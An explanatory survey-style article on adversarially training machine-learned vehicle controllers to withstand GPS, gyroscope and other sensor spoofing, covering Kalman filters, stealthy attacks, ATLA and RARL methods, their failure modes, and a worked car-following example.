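# Adversarial training of vehicle controllers against sensor spoofing

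## Sensor spoofing and the learned vehicle controller

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learned vehicle controller for attacks by having it practise under them. In sensor spoofing, an attacker sends a sensor a deceptive signal so that it reports something false. For example, an attacker can broadcast counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the genuine ones. A GPS receiver that locks onto them computes whatever position the attacker has chosen, and the controller steers, brakes or climbs accordingly. Adversarial training feeds the controller such false readings over many simulated journeys so that it learns to control the vehicle acceptably despite them.

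Researchers have tried adversarial training against sensor spoofing on cars, small wheeled robots (rovers) and drones. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, shows that all three share a basic architecture. But a car has to know its position to within a lane, so it relies heavily on combining several sensors. A drone has to keep itself upright, and its lowest-level controller may correct its orientation 400 times a second using motion sensors alone. Because of these differences, success on one kind of vehicle is weak evidence that the training will work on another.

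### The control loop

A self-driving vehicle repeats the same control cycle, which *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes for drones and rovers. GPS measures position, a gyroscope measures rotation, an accelerometer measures acceleration, and cameras or laser scanners (LiDAR) detect the surroundings. A state estimator merges these sensor readings into an estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. The controller compares that estimate with where the vehicle ought to be and sends commands to the actuators (motors, steering and brakes). The actuators carry out the commands, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again.

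The usual estimator is a Kalman filter. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe its two steps. The filter first predicts the new state from the old one and the motion sensors. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the gap between prediction and measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is large when the prediction is uncertain or the sensor is supposed to be precise.

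Spoofing changes a sensor's reading from the true value y to y + b, where b is called the bias. Suppose a vehicle is standing still, K is 0.2, and the attacker adds 10 metres to the GPS position. The first correction moves the estimate 2 metres from the truth, the second brings the error to 3.6 metres, and if no other sensor corrects the estimate, the error keeps growing towards 10 metres. The rest of the loop still works correctly, but the controller computes its command for the wrong position.

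Other sensors usually limit the position error that GPS spoofing causes. In the car system that Shen and colleagues analysed, most attacks on GPS alone produced only small errors. But at times when the filter's estimate was uncertain, the spoofed signal could dominate until the filter began rejecting the accurate sensors. The consequences can be serious even if the car detects every obstacle around it, because in many highly automated cars only the positioning system checks whether the car is still on the road. A sideways error of little more than 90 centimetres can be enough to take the car off the road.

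In one SpecGuard experiment, Dash and colleagues added a bias to the gyroscope readings of a real rover as it drove in a straight line with an obstacle all along its right side. The rover's heading, which should have stayed at zero, swung between −10 and 30 degrees. The rover veered right and hit the obstacle five seconds after the attack began. They added the bias in software, between the sensor and the control loop, as studies of defences generally do, because beaming a deceptive signal at a moving vehicle is difficult.

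### How a controller learns

The controllers in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) defines its parts. An observation is the information that reaches the controller at one moment, which may differ from the true state of the world. An action is what the controller does, such as turning or slowing down. The reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to collect the most reward over a whole journey, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones.

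The reward is where the designer says what good driving is. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, use this one for a drone flying to a waypoint:

reward = R·exp(−λ × distance to waypoint) − w₁ × (distance moved since the last step) − w₂ × tilt − w₃ × (change in command)²

The first term rises sharply as the drone nears its goal. The other three penalize lurching, leaning, and jerky commands, and the weights w₁, w₂, and w₃ set the size of each penalty.

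Researchers train the controller in a simulator because an untrained controller crashes constantly. The simulator also tracks the vehicle's true state, so researchers can falsify the controller's observations and still compute the reward from the vehicle's actual position.

Two training algorithms recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from journeys driven with the current policy and clips each update. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a study of driving controllers, notes that this clipping prevents abrupt changes in the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy and adds a bonus for varied actions.

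Ordinary training of this sort does not teach a controller to discount its sensor readings. In simulation, Dash and colleagues tested an unprotected PPO drone controller under GPS spoofing as a baseline for ARMOR. It crashed in every mission without completing any.

### Spoofing compared with noise, faults and other attacks

Real sensors are never exact, so every vehicle already tolerates some error. It is tempting to treat spoofing as more of the same. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, keep the two apart in their model of a drone's measurements:

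y = Cx + e + d

Here x is the true state and C describes which parts of it each sensor measures. The noise d affects all the sensors, and its size never exceeds a known limit. The attack e is zero for most sensors and can take any value for the rest. An engineer can therefore design for the worst value of d, but not of e unless something outside the sensor restricts it.

Faults resemble attacks more closely than disturbances do, since a broken sensor can also be wildly wrong. But unlike a fault, an attacker can time the error and shape it to do the most harm, so methods built for disturbances and faults work less well against attacks. In the SpecGuard simulations, Dash and colleagues tested two earlier recovery methods designed to ignore brief fluctuations in the readings. Each saved only 17% of missions under slowly growing attacks, compared with 37.5% to 46% for the earlier methods under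 sudden ones. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the methods' inability to tell a slowly growing attack from noise.

An attacker may also alter the controller's commands instead of its sensor readings. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) study drones in which malicious software overwrites a command after the controller computes it and before the motors execute it. The motors receive a + b, the intended action plus a bias, while the controller's inputs and outputs both look normal. Protection against sensor spoofing helps very little against this attack. When they corrupted a single command, the spoofing-resistant ARMOR controller finished 50% of its missions and an unprotected learned controller finished 40%. Neither controller finished any missions when they corrupted all four commands.

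Hostile driving by other road users is a separate problem from sensor spoofing. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which someone drives a real car along a path designed to make the victim's software mispredict where that car is going. The victim's sensors measure the path accurately, and the error occurs later, in the prediction. Many studies of robust driving train a controller against aggressive traffic of this kind, so their results are not evidence about how the controller handles false sensor readings.

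### Overt and stealthy attacks

Spoofing attacks come in two broad styles. The first, an overt attack, injects a large bias at once. For example, a spoofed GPS position might jump 50 metres between consecutive readings, which is about the largest jump most receivers accept, according to Dash and colleagues. The error immediately corrupts the position estimate and sends the vehicle off course.

Such a jump is also easy to detect. Many Kalman filters include an outlier test that compares each reading with the prediction. In the simplest case, the test squares the gap between them, divides by the expected variance, and flags the reading if the result exceeds 3.841, a gap of about two standard deviations. The filter may then discard the reading or give it less weight.

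A stealthy attack evades the test by starting with small errors. Each false reading lies close to the prediction, partly because earlier false readings have already shifted the prediction. ARMOR's evaluation includes two standard patterns for GPS: a ramp, in which the bias grows at a constant rate, and a staircase, in which it rises by a fixed amount at regular intervals. Dash and colleagues ran a stealthy GPS attack on a real drone during their SpecGuard work. The drone had climbed to 10 metres and was heading for the first of four waypoints when the attack began. It drifted from its path for about four seconds, then swerved down and to the left, leaving its permitted area and dropping below its minimum altitude.

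### Why limits on actions are not enough

If the danger lies in what the vehicle does, it might seem simpler to forbid dangerous commands. Two well-established techniques do this. One is a shield, which *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes as a mechanism that monitors a controller while it runs and overrides any action that would break a formal safety rule. The other is a control barrier function. It assigns to each state x a safety margin h(x), positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and it limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

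h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1

A safety filter then selects, from the commands that satisfy this condition, the one closest to what the controller proposed.

Shields and barrier functions both need to know the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges that a shield requires at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Spoofing leaves that model intact but corrupts the state fed into it. In *ARMOR*, Dash and colleagues make this their central objection to both techniques. Under GPS spoofing, they argue, each small deviation can fall within the permitted limits while together the deviations carry the drone somewhere dangerous.

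For example, suppose a drone must stay to the right of a boundary at −3 metres and is at −2.8, a true margin of 0.2 metres. With γ set at 0.5, the filter should let it move at most 10 centimetres closer. If spoofing adds 1.5 metres to the position reading and the filter relies on that reading, it places the drone at −1.3, computes a margin of 1.7 metres, and permits a move of 85 centimetres. That move puts the drone 65 centimetres outside the boundary, even though the safety condition, as the filter computes it, is satisfied at every step.

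Tan and colleagues tested something similar on a real drone with a conventional controller and a safety filter. The drone flew around a square whose corners were 20 centimetres inside a boundary at ±3 metres. When they shifted one position reading by 1.5 metres in software, the drone left the safe area. In a simulation with a larger square, a smaller shift of half a metre did no harm because the filter's built-in buffer absorbed it.

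Action limits can help against spoofing, though Dash and colleagues come near to calling them useless. Tan and colleagues repaired theirs with an improved filter that assumes an attacker controls at most a given number of sensors. The filter considers every combination of sensors that could be sound, computes the states consistent with each, and permits only commands that are safe in all of those states. With this filter, the drone returned to the safe area and stayed there. However, the filter tolerates only one false measurement out of eight, and when no command is safe for every candidate state, the drone receives an order to stop. The repair correctly addresses the state estimate, since an action limit is only as reliable as the estimate it uses.

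### Where adversarial training fits

Adversarial training is one of several defences, which act at different points in the control loop. Hardened sensors are designed to block false signals, for example by randomising the timing of a LiDAR's laser pulses, but they often require new hardware and each protects only itself. Detection methods check for contradictions between sensors. A recent example for cars, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), uses a model that processes images and text to compare the manoeuvre implied by GPS with the camera view, speed and rate of turn. Its test attacks include a GPS position that freezes while the car is moving and one that drifts while the car is stationary. However, an alarm does not determine what the vehicle should do next, and a drone that lands immediately may come down somewhere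 dangerous or be captured by the attacker. Recovery methods respond to the alarm by replacing the suspect readings with estimates or switching to a special controller. Adversarial training changes the controller itself so that it can keep driving despite false readings, in principle without waiting for an alarm. It can also be combined with other defences, as SpecGuard does with recovery. In *ARMOR*, Dash and colleagues raise the main doubt about adversarial training, arguing that, besides being resource-intensive, it produces a controller that can handle only the attack patterns it has already encountered.

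## How training against an attacker works

In the usual method of adversarial training, a second program, the training attacker, searches for the false readings that do the most harm within a set limit, rather than taking attacks from a list. It searches again each time the controller improves. The source of the attacks partly determines whether training can prepare the controller for more than a few familiar patterns.

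### The objective

Controller and attacker compete over one quantity, the discounted reward that the vehicle collects on a journey:

max over π, min over ν, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Each time step t unfolds like this:

δ_t = ν(s_t), with no component of δ_t larger than ε

a_t ~ π(s_t + δ_t)

s_{t+1} ~ P(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the true state, which includes the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and whatever matters around it. The attacker's rule ν turns the true state into a bias δ_t, and s_t + δ_t is the observation. The controller's policy π turns the observation into an action a_t. P is the simulator's physics, which produces the next true state from the current one and the action. The sign ~ marks a random draw, since both policy and physics may be random, and E averages over that randomness. The reward r_t depends on the true state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes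 later rewards count for less. The perturbation bound is ε. If some sensors are easier to falsify than others, each sensor k can have its own bound τ_k.

The first line reads from the inside out. For any given controller, the attacker looks for the biases that minimize that controller's reward. The designer wants the controller with the highest minimum reward.

Suppose a car has drifted 1 metre left of its lane's centre and the attacker adds a bias of 1 metre to the right. The controller receives a reading of zero and steers straight ahead. The simulator computes the car's next state and the reward from its true position, 1 metre off centre, so the false reading does harm only by changing the controller's action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, contrasts this with attacks on a vehicle's dynamics, which alter the next state whatever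 the controller does.

The results of training depend heavily on the bound placed on the attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge that a vehicle must cross. If the attacker can completely corrupt the observations on the bridge, no amount of training will get the vehicle across, whereas the same corruption may do little damage on open ground. According to the survey, as the range of permitted attacks becomes extremely large, the best policy is reduced to picking every action with equal probability. If the bound is too small, the controller learns very little.

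Most experiments on the general method use simulated walking robots instead of vehicles. In these experiments, ε is typically between 0.05 and 0.15 on rescaled readings, and the attacker can change every reading at once. Small changes to every reading are a rather different threat from a 50-metre jump on a single GPS receiver.

### One round of training

Nobody can solve this objective exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates a solution by alternating between training the controller and training the attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version for false observations, called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

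In one half of a round, the controller stays frozen while the attacker learns. The simulator runs a batch of journeys. At every step, the attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a bias, which the program clips to the bound. The controller acts on the falsified observation, the vehicle moves, and the simulator computes the controller's reward r_t. The attacker receives −r_t, which makes the game zero-sum. After the batch, an ordinary learning algorithm, here PPO, adjusts the attacker's network to make biases that led to low driving rewards more likely.

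The attacker needs no access to the controller's inner workings because it trains with the controller as part of its simulated environment. Because it learns from cumulative reward, it can accept less damage now to cause more later. On a simulated running robot with an unprotected PPO controller, the strongest earlier attack cut the reward from 7,117 to 489. The learned attacker cut it to −660 by making the robot run the wrong way.

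In the other half of the round, the attacker stays frozen and the controller learns. The simulator runs a fresh batch under the attacker's biases, and PPO makes the more rewarding actions more likely. The controller learns from the falsified observations because those are all it will have once deployed, and when Zhang and colleagues used the true states instead, performance got worse. Then the controller is frozen again and the attacker trains against the new version. In the ATLA experiments, each side got one update per round, and the controller went first, against an untrained attacker. When training ends, the designer discards the attacker, so it adds no computation to the finished vehicle.

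The second learner slows training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that it doubles the number of training steps, and proposes an alternative that can learn from stored experience. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that training one simulated robot took about 2.1 times as long with ATLA as with ordinary PPO, and 3.9 times as long with a variant called PA-ATLA. PA-ATLA's attacker, introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), first picks a target action for the controller and then calculates a bias that pushes the controller towards it.

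### Scripted attackers and simultaneous training

A designer can use a fixed rule instead of a second learner. The simplest rules add a pattern, such as a ramp or a staircase, to the GPS position. Other rules calculate the bias. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), the training attacker calculates which small changes would most disturb the actions of a frozen, already trained controller, then applies those changes to a fraction of each training batch for the new controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones keeping their distance from one another, describes an earlier attacker that uses a formula to shift the observation based on the slope of the controller's own estimate of future reward. This avoids the instability of a learned attacker. Fixed rules take little compute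 and are repeatable, but they can't adapt to target new weaknesses as the controller changes.

Randomly varying friction, mass or sensor noise is a separate technique called domain randomisation. It covers a range of conditions without searching for the worst ones.

Training can also update both learners at once from the same journeys. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that most existing methods use some form of gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts the attacker's parameters to lower the controller's reward and the controller's parameters to raise it. When both update at once, each adapts to a version of its opponent that has already changed, whereas alternating updates at least keep the opponent fixed while one side learns.

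### Origins in disturbance forces

The alternating loop began with physical forces rather than sensors. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted controllers that would still work when moved from a simulator to the real world, where friction and mass never exactly match the model. They treated every such mismatch as an extra force on the body, an idea from robust control theory, and trained an attacker to apply the forces.

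The attacker pushed at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot or the centre of a pole balanced on a cart. It learned some subtle tactics. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

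The RARL controllers handled changes in mass and friction better than ordinary ones, and they lost almost no performance when there was no disturbance. Without disturbance, the best RARL controller for the running robot scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one, and on two other robots RARL scored about 1% lower. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same zero-sum training loop to small aircraft, using PPO.

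In all the RARL experiments, however, the controller received the true state. It learned to brace against a push it could measure, so these encouraging clean scores do not carry over to spoofing. (Its scores on drones under false readings belong with the results on unseen attacks.)

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provided the theory for false readings. It opens with a car that plans its route from an erroneous GPS position and hits a wall. The paper's model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, is an ordinary decision problem plus a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. The analysis assumes that the attacker chooses from B(s) based only on the current state.

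For a fixed controller, they proved, the strongest such attack has a definite value that a computer can calculate. Let V(s) be the reward still to come from state s under the worst attack. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [r + γV(s′)]

where ŝ is the false state, the controller acts on ŝ, and s′ is the next true state reached from s. Start with any guess for V, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the guesses converge on the answer. The 2021 paper put this to practical use: since attacking a frozen controller is an ordinary learning problem, standard algorithms can train the attacker. With neural networks the result is only approximate. A learned attacker therefore shows how badly a controller can do, but a better attacker might still push it lower.

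Finding the best controller is harder. In ordinary decision problems, some fixed choice of action for each state is always at least as good as acting at random. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example where this fails under attack. When the attacker swaps the observations, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward, while a policy that ignores the observations and acts at random still earns some.

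They also proved that an optimal controller need not exist, at least among those that act on the current observation alone. In this theorem, an optimal controller must do at least as well as every other controller from every starting state. Sometimes doing better from one state means doing worse from another, so no controller is best from every state. Designers therefore lose ordinary reinforcement learning's guarantee that an optimal controller exists, but they can still compare controllers by their average reward over realistic starting states.

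Limiting the attacker to the current state does not reduce the expected damage it can do to a frozen controller without memory. The attacker faces an ordinary decision problem, in which remembering the past brings no advantage. A stealthy ramp, which depends on elapsed time, can therefore do no more expected damage than the worst memoryless attack within the same bound. Ramps become useful when something on board compares readings over time, such as an outlier test or a controller with memory.

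### Why memory helps

When the spoofing attacker is frozen, the controller faces a partially observed problem. Several true states can produce the same observation, and the history of observations and actions helps the controller tell them apart.

Suppose a vehicle is on a straight road and its position reading can be wrong by at most 2 metres. The reading is 10, so the true position is between 8 and 12. The vehicle then drives forward exactly 5 metres, which puts it between 13 and 17. The next reading is 18, which alone allows positions from 16 to 20. Only positions from 16 to 17 fit both ranges, so the range of possible positions has shrunk from 4 metres to 1.

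The 2021 paper demonstrates the effect on a small grid with traps, where the attacker can shift the reported position by one square. Under this attack, the best memoryless policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. An exact planning program computed a policy with eight memory states against the same attacker, and that policy reaches the target almost as well as if nobody interfered.

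For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues gave the controller an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. They also tested a smoothing penalty, which applies when a slight change in the observation changes the controller's action. The table gives average rewards on four simulated robots, first without attack and then under the most damaging of hundreds of attackers.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
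|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Smoothing penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
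| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory gave little protection without adversarial training, but adding it to ATLA raised the worst-case reward on all four robots. The smoothing penalty alone, which needs no second learner, beat plain ATLA under attack on all four, and the combination did best. So a good part of the protection in this line of work does not come from training against an attacker.

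Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested a method that tracks the possible true states, as in the road example, and picks the action whose worst outcome across them is best. They separated the effect of what the controller learned in training from that of the rule it used to pick actions afterwards. On two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule to pick actions after training. A controller that had collected its experience under attack, but then picked actions in the normal way, did about as well as one with standard training.

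The set-up explains much of this poor result for adversarial training. The learning update in these experiments used the true states, so the attacks changed which situations the controller visited, but it still learned the values of an undisturbed world. ATLA instead updates the controller on the falsified observations. The experiments show that collecting data under attack is not enough, but they do not establish how much a controller gains by learning from the false readings.

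### What exposure can change in a controller

A controller can earn a higher reward under attack in at least four ways, and these fail under different attacks. The reward alone does not show which one the controller uses.

The controller may have learned to rely on sensors that were not attacked in training. If training falsifies GPS but leaves the camera and wheel speeds alone, actions that follow the accurate sensors earn more reward, so the controller learns to give GPS less weight. Varying one sensor at a time should then show that its steering responds less to GPS, and more to the camera or wheel speeds, than an ordinary controller's does. It should also do no better than an ordinary controller, or even worse, when an attacker falsifies the sensors it now relies on. Training that falsifies every reading equally creates much less incentive for this shift.

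A controller with memory may use past readings to notice implausible changes. A car cannot move 10 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, and a controller that has learned this should largely disregard such a jump. To test for this, researchers can give the controller the same current reading after different histories. A sudden 10-metre bias should have little effect, one that grows slowly to 10 metres should have much more, and wiping the memory should remove the controller's resistance to the sudden jump.

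A third possibility is that the controller simply reacts less to small changes in its input. Schott and colleagues expect attacks on observations to have this effect, along with teaching the network to filter out noise. The 2020 paper supplies a mathematical reason why it should help:

largest loss of reward ≤ α × D

D is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the controller's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted false version of it. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times that reward, but the total loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The inequality gives a tighter limit than this only when D is below about 0.01, so it is a good argument for smoothing but a poor estimate of how much protection smoothing gives.

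Testers can detect reduced sensitivity by slightly shifting the readings, then shifting the vehicle itself by the same amount, and measuring how much the command changes each time. A memoryless controller cannot distinguish a real 1-metre error from a false one, so if it responds weakly to the false error, it will also be slow to correct the real one. On the hopping robot, the strongest smoothing penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the clean reward to 1,436, compared with 3,705 at the setting in the table.

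Finally, the controller may drive more cautiously, with lower speeds and wider gaps. Journeys then take longer and distances to obstacles are larger even when nobody is attacking. The worst-case rule that Venkatesh and colleagues tested was overcautious on their first grid because the set of possible states rarely narrowed to one, so the controller kept guarding against positions it was not in. Caution depends less than the other three on which sensor the attacker picks, since a wide gap absorbs an error from any source as long as the error is smaller than the gap.

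### How the training goes wrong

The controller and the attacker may cycle through the same strategies. For example, suppose an attacker can falsify either GPS or the wheel-speed sensor, but not both. When the controller learns to rely on the wheel-speed sensor, the attacker switches to falsifying it. The controller then returns to GPS, and the attacker switches back too. Each change helps against the opponent's latest strategy, but the controller may be no safer after twenty rounds than after two.

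The same thing happens in a simple game where one side chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both sides adjust at once, by 0.1 times the slope, their distance from the balance point grows by half a percent per step, or about 64% over 100 steps. If they take turns, they circle the point without settling on it.

Real training can behave like this too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that RARL may fail to converge even on linear-quadratic problems, the simplest standard case in control theory. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) attributes the problem to the uneven shape of the objective when both sides are neural networks, and proposes rewarding both learners for varied behaviour.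 *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a theorem that, in certain two-player zero-sum games, the average of play over time converges to the balance point. But a designer normally installs one controller from the end of training, not an average of all of them.

Overfitting to one attacker is harder to notice because the training scores look good. Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that training against a fixed attacker carries this risk, and using a learned attacker reduces the risk but does not remove it. In experiments in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ATLA and PA-ATLA controllers each did better against the type of attacker they had trained with.

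Andam and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, attacking each controller with 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. The attacker settings that did the most damage to one defence were seldom the most damaging to another, so a small set of attackers can easily miss a controller's weakness. ATLA's reward on the half-cheetah fell from 5,401 without attack to 343 at worst, and on the walker from 6,132 to 222. The worst cases reported in the 2021 paper were 2,170 and 2,213. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Andam and colleagues rewrote the software and used a newer simulator, but they suggest that the early results overstated ATLA's robustness.

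Andam and colleagues are promoting a competing method that uses no second learner. It reweights journeys from ordinary training to estimate the reward they would have received if attacks had pushed the controller towards its worst actions. The method had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots they tested, but its clean reward on the walker was 4,627, well below ATLA's.

The third common failure is that the controller drives badly when nobody is attacking. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried simply adding gradient-based attacks to standard PPO training. The hopping robot's clean reward fell from 3,168 to 174 with attacks on half the training steps, and to 6 with attacks on all of them. Its reward under attack fell as well. ATLA did far less damage, but the half-cheetah still lost about a quarter of its clean reward in the table above.

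Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driving controller can mistake falsified observations for clean ones and so never learn what to do in the undisturbed case. They constrain the controller to act similarly on both. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, describe a more basic problem. If an attack disables the controller completely, the controller gets no rewards to learn from. Their attacks rearranged objects in a cooking game rather than interfering with sensors, but the difficulty is the same. They first use supervised learning to teach the controller to act under attack much as it did before, and only then begin adversarial training.

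Schott and colleagues adjust the attacker instead. Their method sets the attack strength separately for each situation, so that the driver can still earn a fixed share of the reward at stake. If a perfect driver could earn 100 from some point without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, 80 is at stake, and a share of one half means that the attack must leave at least 60 attainable. The attack therefore has to be weak on the narrow bridge but can be strong in open ground. With intermediate shares, the resulting controllers withstood a wider range of attack strengths than controllers trained at one fixed strength or at random strengths, and they maintained their performance when not under attack.

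## A worked example: following a car with falsified speed readings

In an early use of adversarial training, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018) simulate one car following another while an attacker falsifies the following car's readings of the leader's speed. The model contains two speeds and one distance, so a reader can work out by hand how much harm a false reading can do and how much of that harm a well-trained car could avoid.

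### Four readings of one speed

The following car gets the leader's speed from a camera, a radar, a beacon (a radio message in which the leader reports its own speed) and a roadside sensor. It combines the four into a weighted average:

estimate = w₁ × camera + w₂ × radar + w₃ × beacon + w₄ × roadside, with the weights adding up to 1

The car then moves its own speed towards the estimate, following General Motors' first car-following model:

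acceleration = λ × (estimated speed of leader − own speed)

The reaction parameter λ is 1 per second, so a car travelling 1 m/s slower than the estimate accelerates at 1 m/s². This law is fixed. The car learns only how to weight the four readings, and it can change these weights at every time step.

The attacker adds a bias to each reading k, up to the bound τ_k. Ferdowsi and colleagues envisage lasers aimed at the camera and radar, and interception of the two radio messages. Tampering with a message is not sensor spoofing in the strict sense, but the car receives a false number either way. The bounds are there because a wildly wrong speed would give the attack away. They are 0.5 m/s for the camera, 1 m/s each for the radar and the beacon, and 1.5 m/s for the roadside sensor. (The printed subscripts are garbled, but the order of the sensors implies this assignment.)

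Success and failure depend on the distance between the cars:

regret = (actual gap − safe gap)²

The attacker's reward is the regret and the car's reward is minus the regret, so the game is zero-sum. Because of the square, the attacker gains equally from a gap that is too short, which risks a collision, and one that is too long, which wastes road space.

### What the weights can achieve

Ferdowsi and colleagues do not calculate the best weights, but their bounds make it easy to do so if one ignores ordinary sensor noise. The error in the estimate is the weighted sum of the biases. The table gives the largest possible error, in m/s, for four choices of weights under three kinds of attack.

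| Weights | All four attacked | Only beacon attacked | Only camera attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All on the camera | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All on the beacon | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One third each, none on the beacon | 1.0 | 0 | 0.17 |

If the attacker can falsify only the beacon, giving it zero weight removes the error. If the attacker can falsify all four readings, the safest choice is to rely on the camera, which has the tightest bound. No weighting can then guarantee an error below 0.5 m/s, because the attacker can add 0.5 m/s to every reading. The weights add up to 1, so this shifts the estimate by exactly 0.5 m/s. The readings still agree with one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

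The table also shows that a good response to one attack may be useless against another. A car that has learned to ignore the beacon and rely on the other three is no better protected against an attack on all four than a car that weights them all equally.

Without an attacker, the most accurate average weights each sensor by the inverse of its noise variance, so a sensor with half the typical error gets four times the typical weight. In these simulations, the beacon is the most accurate source, followed by the camera, the radar and the roadside sensor. A designer who considered only noise would therefore rely mainly on the beacon, and an attacker would then gain the most by falsifying its readings.

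### From a speed error to a lost gap

Suppose the leader drives at a constant speed and the attacker keeps the estimate 0.5 m/s too high. The follower speeds up until it is travelling 0.5 m/s faster than the leader. With λ = 1 per second, after t seconds the gap has shrunk by

0.5 × (t − 1 + e^(−t)) metres

That comes to 9.5 metres after 20 seconds and 49.5 metres after 100. The car-following law does not stop this, because it responds only to speeds and not to the gap.

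Ending the attack does not restore the gap either. The follower loses another half metre while slowing to the leader's speed, then stays at the shorter distance. A 20-second attack at 0.5 m/s therefore shortens the gap by 10 metres in total, whatever the value of λ. In general, the total change in the gap is the sum over time of the errors in the speed estimate.

This makes a steady bias much more harmful than noise of the same size. Over 100 seconds, a constant bias of 0.5 m/s in the estimate moves the gap by about 50 metres, while independent random errors of typically 0.5 m/s, occurring ten times a second, largely cancel and move it by about 1.6 metres.

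The follower's speed, by contrast, soon stops depending on old errors. With readings every T seconds, the law becomes

new speed = λT × estimate + (1 − λT) × old speed

so the influence of any past reading shrinks by a factor of 1 − λT at each step. Ferdowsi and colleagues calculate how long it takes for this influence to fall to one thousandth, and conclude that the car needs to remember 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds. Their stated sampling period of T = 1 does not fit. With λ = 1 it would make the factor zero, and the car would adopt each new estimate immediately and need no memory at all. A period of 0.1 seconds gives a factor of 0.9, and 0.9 to the power of 66 is just under 0.001, so T must have been 0.1.

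Small speed errors also accumulate in more recent simulations with a more realistic car-following law. In *TRACER*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated six cars on a 300-metre ring road and attacked the one with adaptive cruise control for 30 seconds. They compared methods of recovering the trajectory it should have followed. In one attack, the car received another vehicle's data about the car ahead. A Transformer, a standard sequence model, recovered the speed to within 0.053 m/s on average, but its gap was wrong by 1.26 metres. Yang and colleagues' method had a larger average speed error, 0.071 m/s, but a gap error of 0.28 metres. A low average speed error is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the gap error depends on whether the speed errors cancel.

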